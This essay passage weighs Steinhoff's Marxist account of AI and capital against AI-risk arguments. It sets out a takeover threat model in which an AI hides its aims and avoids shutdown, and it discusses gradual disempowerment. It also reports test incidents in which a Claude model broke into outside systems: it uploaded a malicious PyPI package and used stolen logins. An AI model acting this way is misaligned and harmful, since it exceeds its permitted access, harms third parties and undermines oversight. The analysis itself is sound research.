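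AI companies depend only weakly on the labour behind the old writing that models learn from, since a company that has collected it does not need people to write it again. Steinhoff asks how many generations of AI would have to build one another before their human origin became negligible. The companies' dependence on work they still pay for is harder to dismiss. They hire programmers, doctors and lawyers to write examples and judge answers, and use large numbers of annotators.

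Casilli (2024) argues that annotators and the users who produce content are crucial to AI development but get little recognition or pay. Hoang Minh (2026), in *From Machinery to Social Reproduction*, goes further, arguing that AI reorganises and hides human labour rather than replacing it. That is too strong as a general rule, because a model that writes a program replaces some of a programmer's work, even if other people helped to train it.

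Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli studied workers who prepare data, a group missing from Steinhoff's interviews. They traced the development of a data preparation team at an AI start-up in India and found that as the company codified the work, it valued the team less and the young workers lost skills. This process is much closer to Taylorism than to synthetic automation.

The most direct evidence for Steinhoff's claim would be a lasting fall in the amount of work that companies pay for, including work by contractors and annotators, while their profits kept rising. The share of code that AI writes is less direct evidence, because a laboratory could automate nearly all its programming and still employ as many people as before to choose projects, check results and supply training material. It could even employ more people if it needed fewer for each model but made more models.

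## How his position differs from arguments about AI risk

Many researchers worry about something Steinhoff hardly discusses, which is that an advanced AI system could pursue a goal its makers never intended. Their argument has four steps:

1. Companies are trying to build AI systems that are more capable than people. There is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level, and a company can run many copies of a capable system at once.
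2. Nobody has a reliable way to give such a system exactly the goals its makers want. This is the alignment problem.
3. A system with some other goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both help with almost any goal. People might be in its way.
4. If the system were capable enough, it could act before anyone managed to stop it, perhaps after hiding its aims for a while.

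These arguments don't depend on machines being malicious. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant. Lovely also cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine learning researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A critic can expect superhuman machines and still reject the arguments about risk, for example by claiming that training will get the machines' goals close enough to what people want, or that people will notice bad behaviour in time to correct it.

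### Capital as "a sort of AI"

When DigiLabour asked Steinhoff in 2021 what Marxism adds to other critical writing on AI, he used Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* as an example. Crawford connects AI with environmental damage, exploitation and racial discrimination, but Steinhoff thought the book could not explain why AI was involved in all three. His explanation was capital, which he called "a sort of AI", an algorithm with "the narrow goal of valorizing value", or turning money into more money. Technology, workers and even capitalists have to serve that goal.

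This resembles the AI-risk argument with capital in place of the machine. Both describe a process that pursues one goal regardless of what people want. In his dissertation, Steinhoff quotes the philosopher Tony Smith, who writes that capital "systematically selects for human ends compatible with its end" and represses the others. An AI-risk researcher could say nearly the same of a misaligned superintelligence. They disagree about most of the practical questions:

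| | AI-risk argument | Steinhoff |
|---|---|---|
| What escapes control | An AI system | Capital, which uses AI as equipment |
| What drives it | A goal the system acquired by mistake in training | Competition between firms |
| Who is harmed | Everyone, including the system's owners | Workers first |
| What would help | Alignment research, testing, pauses, regulation | Checking capital's drive to automate |

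If an AGI did exactly what its owner wanted, an AI-risk researcher would regard the alignment problem as largely solved, though the owner might still misuse the machine. For Steinhoff, the same AGI would be an ideal replacement for workers, so solving the alignment problem could worsen the problem that concerns him. Lovely calls a compliant AGI "the worker capitalists dream of", since it would need no wages and would never join a union.

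Steinhoff's argument comes closer to arguments about AI risk in the extreme case, the real autonomy of capital. He and his co-authors consider the possibility that capital might become independent of all human beings, including capitalists. Everyone would then be at risk, as those arguments also claim.

Steinhoff compared capital to a superintelligence in an interview and did not develop the comparison. It is a good way to explain how a goal that nobody chose can organise the work of millions of people. But it doesn't show that capital would be as hard to control as a superintelligence, because capital acts through people, who can strike, vote and pass laws, and it cannot deceive them as a single machine might.

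### The AI ethics paper

Steinhoff's 2023 paper on AI ethics gives his fullest explanation of why companies can't simply decide to behave better. AI ethics here means research and guidelines on topics such as privacy, fairness and accountability. After a series of scandals from 2016 on, technology companies began publishing ethical principles, and by early 2020 one inventory listed 167 sets of guidelines worldwide. Many critics dismissed them as "ethics washing", a form of public relations. Steinhoff agrees with them but thinks the companies also get something more useful from AI ethics.

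Steinhoff starts from the conflict between profit and ethics, which he calls "insoluble". A firm that spends money on ethics without a return falls behind rivals that don't, so it can keep only the ethics that suit its business. He notes that the free-market economist Milton Friedman reached a similar view from the opposite side, since Friedman thought the only social responsibility of business was to increase its profits.

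He then borrows the economist Cecilia Rikap's idea of a "subordinated innovation network", in which a large firm steers the work of outside researchers and turns most of the results into its own property. Rikap and a colleague found that Google had published 6,447 papers by 2019, with 3,397 other organisations as co-authors, but shared only 65 of its 25,538 patents and patent applications. Steinhoff argues that ethics researchers are in a similar position. They may lose their funding if they conclude that profit and ethics cannot be reconciled, but if they accept the business as it is, they help companies make small changes that answer criticism while continuing to collect data.

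Steinhoff tests the theory on attempts to put ethical principles into practice. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because of concerns about misuse, and a 2020 report from the University of California, Berkeley, praised the decision. By 2023 staged release had not become standard in the industry. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, rivals hurried to release their own models, and Google's Bard gave a wrong answer in its first public use. The Berkeley report had also praised Microsoft's internal ethics committee, but in early 2023 Microsoft laid off an entire ethics team. A vice-president had earlier told the team that the priority was to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed".

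These examples support the claim that competition pushes ethics aside. They are weaker evidence that large firms keep the useful results, because none of them shows outside ethics research being used in a Google or Microsoft product. The patent figures cover Google's research in general. Steinhoff describes the work as "a theoretical paper" that would benefit from empirical research. He uses his interviews with people in the field mainly as background, though he quotes two of them on the split between people who work for the large companies and people who don't.

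Steinhoff was writing about AI ethics, so applying his argument to AI safety research is an inference. The same companies employ and fund many safety researchers, which makes the inference tempting, but firms also have a commercial reason to pay for some safety work, because a model that reliably follows instructions is a better product as well as a safer one. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly in the hope of making AI safer, and OpenAI later used this approach to build ChatGPT. This is a clearer example of safety research becoming part of a product than anything in Steinhoff's paper, though the companies' own staff did much of the work.

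### Models that broke out of their tests

A change of owner would not by itself change what an AI system does. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security tests in which a model had to find secret information on a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

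Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model used a free disposable email address to open an account on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described everything as a simulation. Anthropic reran parts of the test with altered evidence to see whether this belief explained the behaviour. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions until the evidence was unmistakable, when it stopped.

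Anthropic concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning and acted recklessly to complete their tasks. It found no evidence that they had goals beyond those tasks, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. The incidents are therefore good evidence that developers cannot fully control how their systems behave, but much weaker evidence that a system would develop its own aims and try to take power.

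They are still hard to explain for anyone who thinks ownership is the whole problem. Anthropic gained nothing from a break-in at a security company, and a public laboratory or a workers' cooperative could have made the same mistake with the same model and had the same trouble. Steinhoff could reply that competition explains why companies develop these models so quickly. Perhaps it does, but a slower or publicly owned developer would still have to train its models not to behave this way.

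Some evidence suggests that such training helps. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but thinks more alignment training may explain part of the improvement. A rate of 30% is still worrying, but companies under competitive pressure did make some progress.

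### Anthropic's promise to pause

Another decision by Anthropic better supports Steinhoff's claim about competition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed in 2023 to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which, if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

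Steinhoff's theory predicts something much like this. A company known for its concern with safety gave up a promise because its rivals might not keep a similar one, and it did so before the situation it feared had arisen. The company said it was worried about the world's safety, not its own profits. That motive would matter little to Steinhoff, because he thinks competition constrains a firm whatever its owners believe.

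Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change that fit his theory less well. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial left the danger unclear. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which the highest level of security for AI models is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A public laboratory would have the same difficulties with testing and security.

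Anthropic also kept its protections against the use of its models to make weapons, and promised regular public reports on risk. It pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, so rivals do sometimes copy a precaution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that explaining the decision by competitive pressure oversimplifies it but "doesn't seem wrong", which seems a fair judgment of how well Steinhoff's claim fits this case.

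### Where the two positions meet

Some AI-risk researchers now worry about a process much like the one Steinhoff describes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society without any machine seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, pay for work is equal to about 60% of national output, and consumer spending is equal to about 70%. Governments have needed educated workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

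As AI takes over more of this work, people are needed less, and organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less attentive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Redistribution might not be enough, because if a government paid everyone an income out of AI profits, citizens would depend on the government more while it depended on them less.

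Much of this could come from Steinhoff, but Kulveit and colleagues do not use the theory of surplus value, so their argument holds even if machines create value. They also consider today's institutions "fairly aligned" with what people want, a much more favorable view of capitalism than his. They think the owners of AI could also lose control if AI systems take over investment decisions and perhaps come to own themselves. Aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not prevent this, because every system could follow its instructions while the economy drifted away from human needs. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

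*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The real autonomy of capital depends on a similar assumption.

Essays on life after AGI make the related argument that money would buy results more easily, while people who live by their work would lose most of their bargaining power. At present, even a very rich person can struggle to get results because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and sometimes unwilling to take the job, whereas firms could copy AI workers as often as they liked. A basic income could keep people who live by their work out of poverty without restoring their bargaining power.

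People who share these fears may propose very different remedies. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that fixating on controlling AI obscures the question of who will control its owners, and recommends competition policy as a critical tool. But Steinhoff thinks competition drives firms to replace workers. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, are closer to Steinhoff. They argue that an economy devoted to endless growth would train AI to pursue growth too, and they propose limiting resource use and treating AI as a commons.

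In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Lovely brought the critique of capitalism and the argument about AI risk together for socialist readers. Lovely is not reassured when friends on the left say that capitalism is "the real misaligned superintelligence", because a more capable system that pursued its goal just as ruthlessly would produce more extreme results. Profit would also make a dangerous system harder to switch off, and Lovely suggests that it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. On this view, competition is one reason to take the AI-risk argument seriously, and a socialist can accept both arguments.

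### Steinhoff's political answer

The dissertation ends with a short and rather uncertain discussion of politics. Steinhoff responds to the investor Kai-Fu Lee's warning about what AI will do if left unchecked by arguing that checking AI means checking capital's drive to replace workers with machines. He says this is beyond the dissertation's scope, but considers a few places to start.

One difference is that Steinhoff considers the bargaining power of AI workers. Dockworkers can hold up a large part of an economy by closing a port, and if AI became basic infrastructure, the engineers who run it could have similar power. So could the low-paid workers who label data, for as long as AI depends on them. Steinhoff is cautious about their chances. After its staff protested, Google gave up its work on a Pentagon drone project but said it would still work with the military in other areas. Resistance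 may also encourage companies to automate faster. The automation of programming since he wrote has probably weakened the engineers' position.

He doubts that the left could take over AI and use it for other purposes, because companies control the necessary hardware, energy, data and skills. *Inhuman Power*, which ends by considering a communist AI, adds that capital develops technology to suit its own needs and that the pursuit of profit can be "baked into the very design of technology", so a revolutionary government might have to redesign the AI it inherited. Steinhoff thinks workers are unlikely to gain control of AI without a fight, but does not say how they might win one.

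Last, Steinhoff tentatively suggests sabotage, which could exploit companies' reliance on models nobody understands. This puts him directly at odds with alignment researchers, who want to understand models better and make them harder to mislead. Sabotaging a hospital's AI system to hurt the company that owns the system would probably hurt patients first.

Steinhoff says little about regulation, though Marx's theory allows for it. A law can bind every firm at once, so a careful firm need not fall behind its competitors. In *Capital*, Marx reports that 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood's, petitioned in 1863 for a law on children's working hours because competition prevented them from limiting the hours voluntarily. Anthropic similarly recommends that outside bodies judge the safety of every leading developer's systems. Marx thought the factory laws were a real gain for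 workers, but observed that owners responded to shorter hours by speeding up their machines. A law on AI safety might likewise prevent a disaster without making firms less eager to replace their staff.
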